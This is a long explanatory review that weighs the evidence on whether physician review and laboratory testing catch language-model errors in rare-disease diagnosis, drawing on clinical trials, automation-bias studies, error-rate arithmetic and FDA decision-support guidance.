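*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which doctors made fewer errors when they worked with a model. The trial used the records of 107 patients at Stanford with suspected inherited heart muscle disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from Google's AMIE system and one without. Three specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments with AMIE and 24.3% of those without, and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4% respectively.

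The cardiologists could check AMIE's opinion against the original heart tracings and scans. In one case, AMIE described an abnormal thickening of the muscle fibres lining the heart that was not in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it concluded that one of two measurements of heart function must be wrong because they differed. The cardiologist found from the chart that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two measurements.

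These are good examples of review working as it should. The cardiologists reported no invented information in 91.6% of cases, but they may have missed some, so the true share could be lower. The improvement was mostly in planning tests and treatment. On diagnosis, the specialists had no clear preference between the assisted and unassisted assessments.

The result most favourable to human review comes from *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 orthopaedic physicians in Beijing diagnosed 40 short cases alone and then again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-level physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. Of the 1,680 pairs of answers, 435 changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

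The physicians had few chances to be misled, so this result doesn't prove that a model's errors do no damage. The model's first answer was right in 36 of the 40 cases, and the physicians may not have known the answers to the other four anyway. The researchers had also warned them that the suggestions could be wrong. Everyone did both rounds on the same day, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the cases twice.

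Reviewers who resist a model's wrong suggestions can also reject its correct ones. In the same data, the model gave the right first answer in 36 cases to each of 42 physicians, for a total of 1,512 correct suggestions. The physicians' final answers were right 1,243 times, so they must have rejected at least 269 correct suggestions, or about 18%.

There is less evidence on real specialists. Yu and colleagues gave 28 physicians five rare blood disease cases each, first without help and then with o1's suggestions and reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the blood specialists did not. With only seven physicians at each level of experience, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit for specialists. When the model's list didn't include the right disease, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse.

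Novices may gain the most. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial of 68 students, reports that those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. This is strong evidence that a model can supply missing knowledge, but we can learn little from it about expert review, because students who could not diagnose a disease themselves were poorly placed to notice the model's errors.

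### Why a laboratory test is a stronger check

A physician who reviews a model's suggestion usually reads the same record the model was given and knows the model's conclusion. If the record lacks an important clue, both may miss it. The physician may also accept the suggestion only because the model's explanation is persuasive. A laboratory test adds new evidence, and its result does not depend on that explanation. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, told Spichak that AI errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases, because people learn less from evidence when it is poor and uncertain.

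An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a model makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are right. A careful reviewer approves 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A reviewer whom the model has swayed approves 95% and 50%. A laboratory test is positive for 95% of the right suggestions and 1% of the wrong ones:

| Check | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Share of accepted suggestions that are right |
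|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Swayed reviewer | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| Careful reviewer, then test | 76 | About 2 | 98% |
| Swayed reviewer, then test | About 90 | About 5 | 95% |

Being swayed nearly halves the reliability of the reviewer's decisions without the test, but barely matters to the patient when the test is used. The swayed reviewer then finds more of the true cases, though this takes 545 tests instead of 260. This is the best argument for the view that review makes errors tolerable, because it holds even if the reviewer is not very good at spotting them.

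The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario relies on the same principle. Its ThinkRare program uses criteria written by experts to search health records for children who may need a genetic referral, but it doesn't name a disease. Specialists then assess and test the children. Spichak reports 21 new diagnoses and a success rate of 70% so far, which suggests that only about 30 children had completed the process.

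In a genetic diagnosis, laboratory confirmation mainly shows that the patient has the variant. This catches sequencing mistakes and variants that a model has made up. It does not prove that the variant caused the illness, which is still partly a matter of expert judgement. Under the ACMG/AMP rules, "likely pathogenic" means more than 90% certain, so some of these classifications will be wrong. A real but harmless variant had misled doctors about some of the Mayo Clinic's long QT patients.

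For a patient with vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment, the Boston model proposed a small deletion in a gene called *S1PR1* as the cause, with an explanation pieced together from several papers. Brownstein was sceptical at first but came to find the reasoning solid. The deletion may well be real, but nobody has yet shown that it causes vitiligo, so the team is investigating and did not count it among the 18.

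A test that measures the disease process itself is more convincing, because its result could contradict the model, the physician and the genetic report. In metachromatic leukodystrophy, a laboratory can measure the enzyme that patients lack. Some healthy people also have low levels of it, so doctors also look for the fatty substances that build up in the disease or for variants in the gene. In amyloidosis, analysing the protein in a tissue sample shows whether the patient has the type that responds to chemotherapy.

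### Diseases that no single test can confirm

Some rare diseases have no such test. Doctors diagnose Behçet's disease, which causes mouth ulcers, genital ulcers and eye inflammation, from the combination of symptoms. They diagnose adult-onset Still's disease, which causes fever, rash and joint pain, largely by ruling out infections, cancers and other inflammatory diseases. They can confirm multiple system atrophy, a degenerative brain disease, only by examining the brain after death.

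About a quarter of rare diseases have no known genetic basis, so DNA sequencing is unlikely to confirm them. Many have other good tests; doctors can confirm acquired haemophilia, for example, by measuring a clotting factor and the antibodies that block it. But the safeguards in the Boston study were designed for genetic diseases, and hospitals cannot assume that the same process would work as well for non-genetic ones.

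Even a genetic disease may lack a usable test if nobody knows whether the patient's variant is harmful. In *Resolving Rare Disease Diagnostic Odysseys*, Li, Jia and colleagues describe a patient with a muscle disease who had gone decades without a diagnosis. Physicians using language models identified the disease after reclassifying a variant of uncertain significance and re-examining old scans and tissue samples. In another patient, reinterpreting a variant led to a change of medication and better control of seizures. The models gave conflicting answers for a third patient, who had an unusual enlarged fluid space in the brain. The series has only six patients and no comparison group, but it suggests how much can depend on a physician's interpretation.

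A negative test can also mislead. In the patient with fatty overgrowth, a reviewer who trusted the normal blood exome could have dismissed RaDaR's correct suggestion. The Boston study did not systematically look for variants found only in some tissues, repeated stretches of DNA, or large rearrangements, so some of its 358 unsolved cases may still have a genetic cause.

When no test can confirm a disease, a doctor can still test for the alternatives. A model may help by listing conditions the doctor had not thought to exclude. Response to treatment is a weaker guide because steroids relieve many inflammatory diseases and can temporarily shrink some lymphomas. A patient with suspected Still's disease may therefore improve on steroids even if the diagnosis is wrong.

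## The view that human review is itself a source of error

Where no test can confirm a diagnosis, a doctor's judgement is the only check on a model's suggestion. Critics of human review argue that doctors often fail at this, accepting many wrong suggestions and rejecting some right ones, and that they are least reliable with diseases they hardly know. Few doctors know much about any particular rare disease, so on this view their review is especially unreliable for rare diseases, where models' suggestions most need checking.

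The best-controlled evidence comes from a trial in which physicians trained to question AI scored 14 percentage points lower when researchers planted errors in its advice. That trial used general cases, not rare diseases. Studies of rare diseases support critics of human review less clearly. In one, physicians who reviewed a model's answers made more than twice as many errors as the model, but only half as many as they had made alone.

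### Planted errors

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could see GPT-4o's own recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

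Nobody had to use the recommendations. Physicians could ignore them and rely on their usual resources, but about 70% in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
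|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right diagnosis first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate how much wrong advice lowered scores, because three of the six cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the group with flawed advice averaged about 28 points lower on the other three. Scores also varied much more in that group, which fits a large drop on some cases better than a small drop on all of them.

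The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it cannot show that bad advice is worse than none. Part of the gap may be due to good advice that the second group never received. Other experiments did compare wrong advice with no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its starting level. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an earlier imaging study in which systematically biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Explaining the predictions raised it to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

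Defenders of review reply that planted errors are far more frequent than natural ones. If a wrong suggestion lowers the score by 28 points, a model that is wrong in one case out of ten would lower the average by only 2.8 points. This objection is fair for common diseases, on which good models are usually right, but much weaker for rare ones. DeepRare's first answer was wrong for 36% of the patients in its contest with specialists, and GPT-5's was wrong for 43% of the first-visit cases in *RareLens*. Planting an error in every second case is therefore not far from what a doctor would meet when using these tools on rare diseases.

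Frequent errors may also make doctors more careful. A doctor who has noticed two bad suggestions in an hour has more reason to check the next one than a doctor who has seen 50 good ones in a row. Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they raised scores by 7.6 points.

Planted errors could also be easier to spot than natural ones. Researchers choose which cases to plant errors in, but a model's own mistakes tend to fall on records that doctors also find difficult, as Yu and colleagues found in their patients with rare blood diseases. Reviewers would then face the model's errors on the cases where they are least equipped to correct them.

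### Errors that nobody planted

Several studies have measured how people respond to a model's mistakes. In one, the randomized trial of rheumatology students *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with GPT-4o did far better overall, but the model made them worse on one of the three cases. The patient in that case was a 20-year-old woman with four months of symptoms, and the right diagnosis was rheumatoid arthritis, a common disease.

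Before they used GPT-4o, 25 of the 34 students in the model group diagnosed the patient correctly. GPT-4o then gave the right answer to only six of the 34 and suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis to 23. That disease starts before the age of 16, so her age should have ruled it out. Afterwards, only 18 students had the right diagnosis, and the number who chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis had risen from one to 13. Two students asked the model about the age limit and kept their correct answers. The error was easy to catch for anyone who knew what to ask, but fewer people would know what to ask about a rare disease.

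Before the students used the model, the more confident ones were more often right, but afterwards their confidence no longer predicted their accuracy. Similarly, in the RaDaR trial, physicians who used that trial's model were more often confidently wrong.

The ALLIANCE trial tested 82 physicians in Germany and Norway on three published cases of rare inflammatory disease (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026). It randomly assigned them to work with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. The cases were Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears; dermatomyositis, which affects the muscles and skin; and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited cause of repeated fevers.

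Physicians who used the model ranked the correct disease first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for those who used their usual resources. The model alone also scored 33.3%, so review did not reduce errors overall. The physicians may have adopted most of the model's answers. The investigators found substantial over-reliance on the model and little under-reliance. Physicians who used it spent an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

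After the physicians in the model group saw the model's answers, their confidence rose by more percentage points than their accuracy. The share of cases they diagnosed correctly rose from 22% to 33%, while their average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57%.

Physicians with the model scored higher than those without it when any of three diagnoses could count (49.2% against 39.2%), although this difference could easily be due to chance. Only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists, so the trial provides little evidence about review by specialists in these diseases. It does resemble a patient with a rare disease first seeing a doctor in another field.

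Mistaken trust in a machine has also led to unnecessary treatment in ordinary practice. The review *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unneeded rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The software was not a language model, and most doctors know atrial fibrillation well. The clinicians could have checked the label by looking at the tracing again, which is much easier than checking a suggestion about a disease they have never seen.

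### Least protection where the reviewer knows least

Experience helps people resist bad advice but doesn't fully protect them from it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

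The product did not exist, and mammograms are very different from a written differential diagnosis, so these figures don't show how large the effect would be in rare diseases. The pattern is more likely to carry over. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do, and people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. A doctor who has never seen POEMS syndrome may have only the model's description of it to compare with the patient. If the model misdescribes the disease or omits a finding that would exclude it, the doctor may not notice.

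Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this view with rare diseases, and found that o1 helped less experienced physicians but not blood specialists. The 28 physicians were split equally among four levels: recent residency graduates, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists, and consultant haematologists. Each physician answered three times for each of five cases: alone, after seeing o1's list of ten diagnoses, and after reading its reasoning and analysis. They could not change earlier answers.

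Before seeing o1's list of diagnoses, both groups of non-haematologists did significantly worse than both groups of haematologists. Afterwards, the four groups no longer differed significantly, because the non-haematologists had improved so much and the haematologists had less room to improve. The list was the useful part, since reading the model's reasoning added no significant benefit for anyone.

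That benefit disappeared when the right disease was missing from the list. The odds that a physician's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high as when the list included it (95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868). Showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help, as the odds ratio for their third answer was 54.

These odds ratios are less alarming than they sound, because they combine physicians who got worse with physicians who merely failed to improve, and a list without the right disease could hardly have helped anyone find it. An interval this wide usually means that one outcome almost never occurred, so probably very few physicians improved after seeing such a list. Yu and colleagues report that some answers got worse, but they do not give the number in the main text, which covers 140 physician-case pairs. The study is good evidence that the benefit depends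 on the model being right, but weaker evidence that a wrong list does harm.

The physicians rated bad lists much less useful than good ones, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis. Their ratings therefore don't show whether they could recognise a bad list before anyone knows the answer, as a reviewer has to in practice.

### Right suggestions that doctors turn down

An early trial pointed to the opposite problem, that doctors may gain little from even a very good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published. The researchers left out extremely rare diseases.

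Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the model, so they had access to a better answer than the one they gave.

Part of this gap may come from how people used the model. The researchers had refined their prompt before testing GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote theirs during the session. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence and next steps, which a model can do quickly and at length. The result for GPT-4 alone comes from only three attempts at the same six cases.

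Later trials have been more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the improvement from GPT-4 as modest.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases as Goh and colleagues with a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's, and pointed out where they differed. Clinicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answer first scored 75% before consulting the system and 82% after. The system alone scored 87%, so clinicians came close to its score when the tool was better designed.

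Review still made some answers worse. Of the 146 cases that clinicians first answered alone, 52 scored higher for the final diagnosis and next steps after the clinicians consulted the system, and 12 scored lower. Nearly all of those 12 dropped by a single point, so the benefits clearly outweighed the harm in these cases.

The same trial also gives a reason to be wary when a doctor and a model agree. Everett and colleagues compared their diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model went first, and in 48% when it received the doctor's answer first, even though it was supposed to analyse the case independently. Agreement in the second arrangement may partly result from the model repeating what the doctor had written.

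### When a check adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer changes the number of errors in two ways, by correcting some wrong answers and by overturning some right ones. Three quantities are enough to work out the result:

- *m* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer corrects.
- *o* is the share of the model's right answers that the reviewer overturns.

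The errors that survive review are *m*(1 − *d*). The model is right in a share 1 − *m* of cases, so the reviewer adds (1 − *m*)*o* new errors. The error rate after review is therefore:

*m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)*o*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of wrong answers and overturns 10% of right ones. These inputs are illustrative. Here is what happens to 1,000 answers from a model with DeepRare's error rate of 36%, and to 1,000 from a much better model:

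| | Model wrong in 36% of cases | Model wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 360 | 50 |
| Corrected by the reviewer | 108 | 15 |
| Right answers overturned | 64 | 95 |
| Wrong answers after review | 316 | 130 |
| Error rate after review | About 32% | 13% |

The same reviewer slightly improves the weaker model and makes the better one more than twice as likely to be wrong. Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, that is, if *md* > (1 − *m*)*o*. Rearranging this gives:

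*m* > *o* / (*d* + *o*)

With the inputs above, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. If the model's error rate is lower than that, this reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. When a model is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors improves its accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about one in 63 of its right answers.

The student trial provides estimates of these quantities from real behaviour. GPT-4o was wrong in 29 of 102 answers. In eight of the other 73 (11%), the students rejected its correct advice and gave a wrong answer. They finished with 79 right answers, which implies that they were right in 14 of the 29 cases where GPT-4o was wrong (48%). They had already solved some of these 14 before they saw the advice. With these figures, the formula gives an error rate of 22.5% after review, down from 28.4% for GPT-4o alone.

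Reviewers did not always improve on the model. These are the shares of wrong first diagnoses in the three studies that allow the comparison:

| Participants | People without the model | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology students, three cases | 67.6% | 28.4% | 22.5% |
| Orthopaedic physicians, 40 rare diseases | 51.9% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| ALLIANCE physicians, three cases | 65.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

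The critics' best evidence on rare diseases is *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which physicians made far more errors than the model they were reviewing, mostly because they rejected correct suggestions. Most of the senior physicians did catch one of the model's mistakes. They correctly diagnosed asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a disorder in which the chest is too narrow, although the model had listed it only as an alternative.

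The comparison favours the model because the cases were short, standardised descriptions and the physicians could not look anything up or examine the patient. A model that gets 90% right on such descriptions would probably do worse on hospital records, and human review might help more there. The researchers also warned the physicians about possible errors, which may have led them to reject more of the good suggestions.

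The formula also wrongly treats *d* and *o* as fixed. A doctor who learns that a model is nearly always right will probably overturn fewer of its answers, but may also stop looking for its errors. The formula also gives harmless and dangerous mistakes the same weight. A reviewer who overturns ten right answers, each time delaying a routine blood test, may still be worth having if they stop one patient from receiving the wrong chemotherapy.

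The right comparison depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. The orthopaedic physicians made about half as many errors with the model as without it, so a hospital that now relies on unaided doctors would have benefited from adding the model. The critics claim only that adding a reviewer does not automatically make an accurate model safer. Most current tools still have error rates on rare diseases above the 25% threshold in the example, so a reviewer like the one described would usually reduce errors slightly. As models improve, the same reviewer could introduce more errors than they correct.

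### Blame without control

Critics also argue that review can be unfair to the reviewer. Holding someone responsible for an error is reasonable if they could have prevented it. To prevent a wrong rare disease diagnosis, a doctor needs to know something about the disease, have time to read the record, and be able to order a test or ask a specialist. For a doctor with none of these, approving the model's suggestion is a formality. But the doctor's name is still on the decision, so they may take the blame for an error the developer made and the hospital gave nobody the means to catch.

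This arrangement could also make errors more likely. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registry entry for the trial by Qazi and colleagues, lists diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of uncritical acceptance. The doctor may assume that the model has already covered the literature, while the developer assumes that the doctor will catch any mistake. Both then have less reason to be careful, and the developer has less reason to fix the fault if the doctor takes the blame.

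A reviewer can also be blamed for disagreeing with the model. In the earlier example of a clinic with 207 flagged patients, the reviewing doctor rightly dismissed 160 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one true case. That patient's record would show that the model named the disease and the doctor overruled it. Probably nobody would count the 160 patients the doctor spared unnecessary tests. A doctor who expects to be judged this way might order a test for everyone the model flags, which would defeat much of the purpose of review.

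Many doctors seem to accept the responsibility willingly. The orthopaedic physicians considered the model reasonably safe as long as they kept the final say. But their opinion of it was almost uncorrelated with how much it improved their accuracy (a correlation of −0.058), so feeling in charge is poor evidence that a doctor is catching errors.

Defenders can answer that doctors already act on laboratory results and colleagues' opinions they cannot check themselves, that patients need one identifiable person who answers for their care, and that being accountable gives a doctor a reason to check. These are good arguments for keeping a doctor responsible for the patient, but they don't justify making that doctor solely responsible for the model. Accountability can make a doctor try harder, but it doesn't give them knowledge of a disease they have never seen. In the case of laboratory results,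 the laboratory has to meet its own standards and answer for its own mistakes, and a doctor who doubts a result can ask for the test to be repeated.

The strength of this objection depends on the reviewer. It applies little to the Boston reanalysis, which had expert reviewers and laboratory confirmation. It applies much more to a general physician who has a few minutes per patient and no test that could settle the question.

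## How review can be arranged to catch errors, and what the rules require

Critics and defenders of human review agree that a hurried doctor with no test available is a weak check on a model. They disagree about whether hospitals can fix this by arranging the review differently, for example by having doctors diagnose the patient before they see the model's list, or by warning them when its answer looks doubtful. Most of these arrangements catch some errors, but they tend to work worst on the rarest diseases. Under American and European rules, clinicians should be able to check a model's suggestion, but little in those rules tests whether they catch its mistakes.

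### Diagnosing before seeing the model's list

If doctors write down their own diagnosis before the software shows them the model's, the model can't influence their first reading of the patient's record. A disagreement then gives them a reason to look again. The hospital can also track how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's, or the reverse, which it needs to know to judge whether review is helping.

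The evidence that answering before seeing the model's analysis protects doctors is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first scored slightly lower in the end than those who saw the analysis first. The orthopaedic physicians in Beijing answered first and never abandoned a right answer. But the rheumatology students also answered first, and some still switched from the right diagnosis to a wrong one. So did the physicians in the RaDaR trial, who ended up confident in most of their wrong answers.

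With rare diseases, the doctor's first answer is often of little use. The RaDaR physicians were right only about 12% of the time before they had help. A doctor who is usually wrong will disagree with the model in most cases, whether the model is right or wrong, so the doctor learns very little from a disagreement. It might work better if the doctor first listed the findings that any diagnosis must explain, such as the upward displacement of the nine-year-old girl's lenses. This takes less knowledge of rare diseases and still gives the doctor something to compare with the model's answer, but researchers would need to test it.

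### Warnings about doubtful answers

The randomized trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings on 72 physicians. Each physician assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations. According to the trial's registry summary, copied on Syfrah, the other group also received a reminder of the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded signal on each case showing how much confidence the recommendation deserved. The signal was based on the average rating from three other models. Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

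If the warnings made no difference to the three cases without errors, they raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, planting errors in half the cases lowered the average score by 14 points, which is about 28 points per case with an error if the other cases were unaffected. The warnings may therefore have recovered about half the points lost to bad advice, assuming that the two trials' scores are comparable. Physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear which part helped.

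Warnings may help less with rare diseases, where the ratings could be wrong more often. Planted errors are a favourable test because the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a model misses an ultra-rare disease because it was trained on little text about it, other models trained on similar text may well rate its wrong answer highly.

Even a rating that was just as good at spotting errors would mislead more often on rare diseases. Suppose it shows red for 70% of wrong suggestions and 20% of right ones, and green for the rest. Here is what would happen to 1,000 suggestions from a model that is usually right, and to 1,000 from one that is right 20% of the time, which is roughly how DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on ultra-rare diseases:

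| | Model right in 90% of cases | Model right in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Green, suggestion right | 720 | 160 |
| Green, suggestion wrong | 30 | 240 |
| **Share of green signals on wrong suggestions** | **4%** | **60%** |
| Red, suggestion right | 180 | 40 |
| Red, suggestion wrong | 70 | 560 |
| **Share of red signals on wrong suggestions** | **28%** | **93%** |

In the second column, a doctor who stopped checking when the signal was green would be wrong more often than right, but the red signals would be reliable. For rare diseases, developers might do better to show only the red signals.

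### Sources that a doctor can check

A model can also cite its sources, so the doctor can check its claims without already knowing the disease. Zhao and colleagues had ten physicians check DeepRare's references. Each of the 180 cases was reviewed independently by three of the physicians, who could also see the patient's information. On average, they judged 95.4% of the references to be reliable and relevant to DeepRare's diagnosis.

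This is far higher than DeepRare's accuracy at diagnosis. Its first answer was wrong in about 43% of cases across the collections. If the same was true of these 180 cases, about 89% of the references behind the wrong diagnoses would have passed the physicians' check, even if every faulty reference belonged to a wrong diagnosis.

A genuine reference can support a wrong diagnosis because it describes the disease, not the patient. Suppose a model suggests homocystinuria for the girl with displaced lenses and cites a real paper that correctly says the disease causes displaced lenses and a tall, thin build. The girl has both, but she has Marfan syndrome. To catch the error, the doctor would have to notice something that homocystinuria doesn't explain, such as lenses that moved upwards instead of downwards.

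DeepRare's failures follow this pattern. Specialists reviewed 200 of them and attributed only five to misuse of the retrieved evidence and five to factual errors in DeepRare's reasoning. In most of the others, DeepRare had weighed the patient's findings wrongly or chosen a look-alike disease. A doctor who checks only the references is therefore unlikely to catch most of these failures.

References still help a doctor with no experience of a disease learn which findings should be present and which would rule it out. They would probably be more useful if the software also had to list the patient's findings that the suggested disease does not explain. For the rarest diseases, the only source may be a report of one or two patients, too few to show how much the disease varies.

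### An independent second opinion

A second model or program can catch an error if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two tools each put the wrong disease first in 40% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4), and they would often name different diseases, which would alert the doctor.

In practice, the tools' errors are related. No tool that reads only phenotype terms can reliably tell CTCF-related disorder from Cornelia de Lange syndrome, so adding a second such tool would give false reassurance. A second opinion is more useful if it draws on different evidence. For example, one tool could read the clinic notes while Exomiser ranks the DNA variants. But a hospital could not use Exomiser to check DeepRare's analysis of an exome, because DeepRare already uses Exomiser's ranking.

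The second tool also has to work without seeing the first answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model was far more likely to list all of the doctor's diagnoses when it had seen them first. The same probably happens when a model receives another model's answer, or when a doctor asks a colleague, "Do you agree that this is POEMS syndrome?"

The evidence on rare diseases comes from past cases, not from trials with doctors. Jiang and colleagues found that agreement between two tools was a useful sign that an answer was right, but they had little success using that agreement to improve diagnoses. A second tool can only reveal a disagreement, and someone still has to decide which tool is right.

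### Sending uncertain cases to a specialist

A hospital could save specialists' time by sending them only the doubtful cases, but a model that is rarely right leaves few cases that are safe to accept. Exomiser shows how this would work out on ultra-rare diseases, using the gap between its first and second scores as the signal. These figures apply the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues measured to 1,000 patients:

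| | Patients | First suggestion right | First suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, largest gap | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Sent to a specialist | 900 | 104 | 796 |

The specialist would still have to see nine patients in ten, and most of the accepted suggestions would be wrong. This might be good enough to choose a cheap blood test, but not to start treatment.

The hospital also has to decide what it wants the signal to detect. The first suggestion may be wrong although the right disease is further down the list, or the right disease may not be on the list at all. Jiang and colleagues show that these problems need different signals. They write the score of disease *d* for patient *x* as the sum of two parts:

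*s*(*d*, *x*) = *b*(*x*) + *r*(*d*, *x*)

Here *b* is the part of the score shared by every disease on that patient's list, and *r* is the part specific to each disease. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels *b*, which helps when *b* varies for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the number of findings someone recorded. But *b* can also indicate whether any disease on the list fits. Suppose one patient's top two diseases score 0.9 and 0.5, and another's score 0.5 and 0.1. The gap is 0.4 for both, but the second patient's best match is much weaker, perhaps because the right disease has no profile in the database.

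The researchers could not test this on their rare disease cases because the right answer was always among the candidates. They instead used a task in which a program searches for abstracts relevant to a scientific claim, and they removed the relevant abstracts for some claims. Of three signals, the gap was the worst at detecting that the answer was missing. If the same holds for diagnosis, a hospital that relied on the gap could overlook patients whose disease isn't in the database, and those patients may need a specialist most.

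A hospital can't choose between these signals from the scores alone. Jiang and colleagues prove this with an example of two hospitals whose software produces identical sets of scores, with half of the first suggestions right at each. The right suggestions are those with the larger gaps at one hospital and those with the higher top scores at the other. Accepting the half with the largest gaps would give 100% accuracy at the first hospital and 50% at the second. A hospital would need confirmed diagnoses to tell which case applies to it, and rare diseases produce few of them.

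Referral also depends on whether a suitable specialist exists. For a disease with three published cases, the most experienced doctor available may never have seen a patient with it.

### A test before treatment

Under the strictest arrangement, risky treatment cannot begin until a test supports the diagnosis. The Boston team similarly required a supporting test before it counted a diagnosis. Requiring a test protects patients even when the reviewer is easily swayed, and if the test is cheap and safe, the decision to order it may need only light review.

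Testing offers no protection for diseases that no test can confirm, and it doesn't help a patient whose disease nobody suggested. Warnings and references also apply only to what the model has already proposed. To add a missing disease, a doctor or another tool has to consider the patient separately, which is a good reason to keep an independent opinion even where testing is reliable.

### What American rules require

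In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose patients is a medical device unless it meets four conditions set by law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued this guidance in final form in January 2026. It is not binding. Software can avoid device regulation if:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments.
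2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads a clinic note and suggests a ranked list of rare diseases could meet the first three. The FDA gives the example of software that provides a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. But the FDA counts a file of a patient's genetic variants as a pattern, so software that interprets such a file is a device. DeepRare, for example, was far more accurate with exome data than without. If a company sold it in the United States, the version that uses exome data would be a device, while the less accurate version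 without it might be exempt.

The fourth condition concerns human review. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works and how well it did in clinical studies. The description should mention any patient groups in which the software hasn't been tested. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data in the patient's record. This would be especially useful for rare diseases, because models do badly when important findings are missing.

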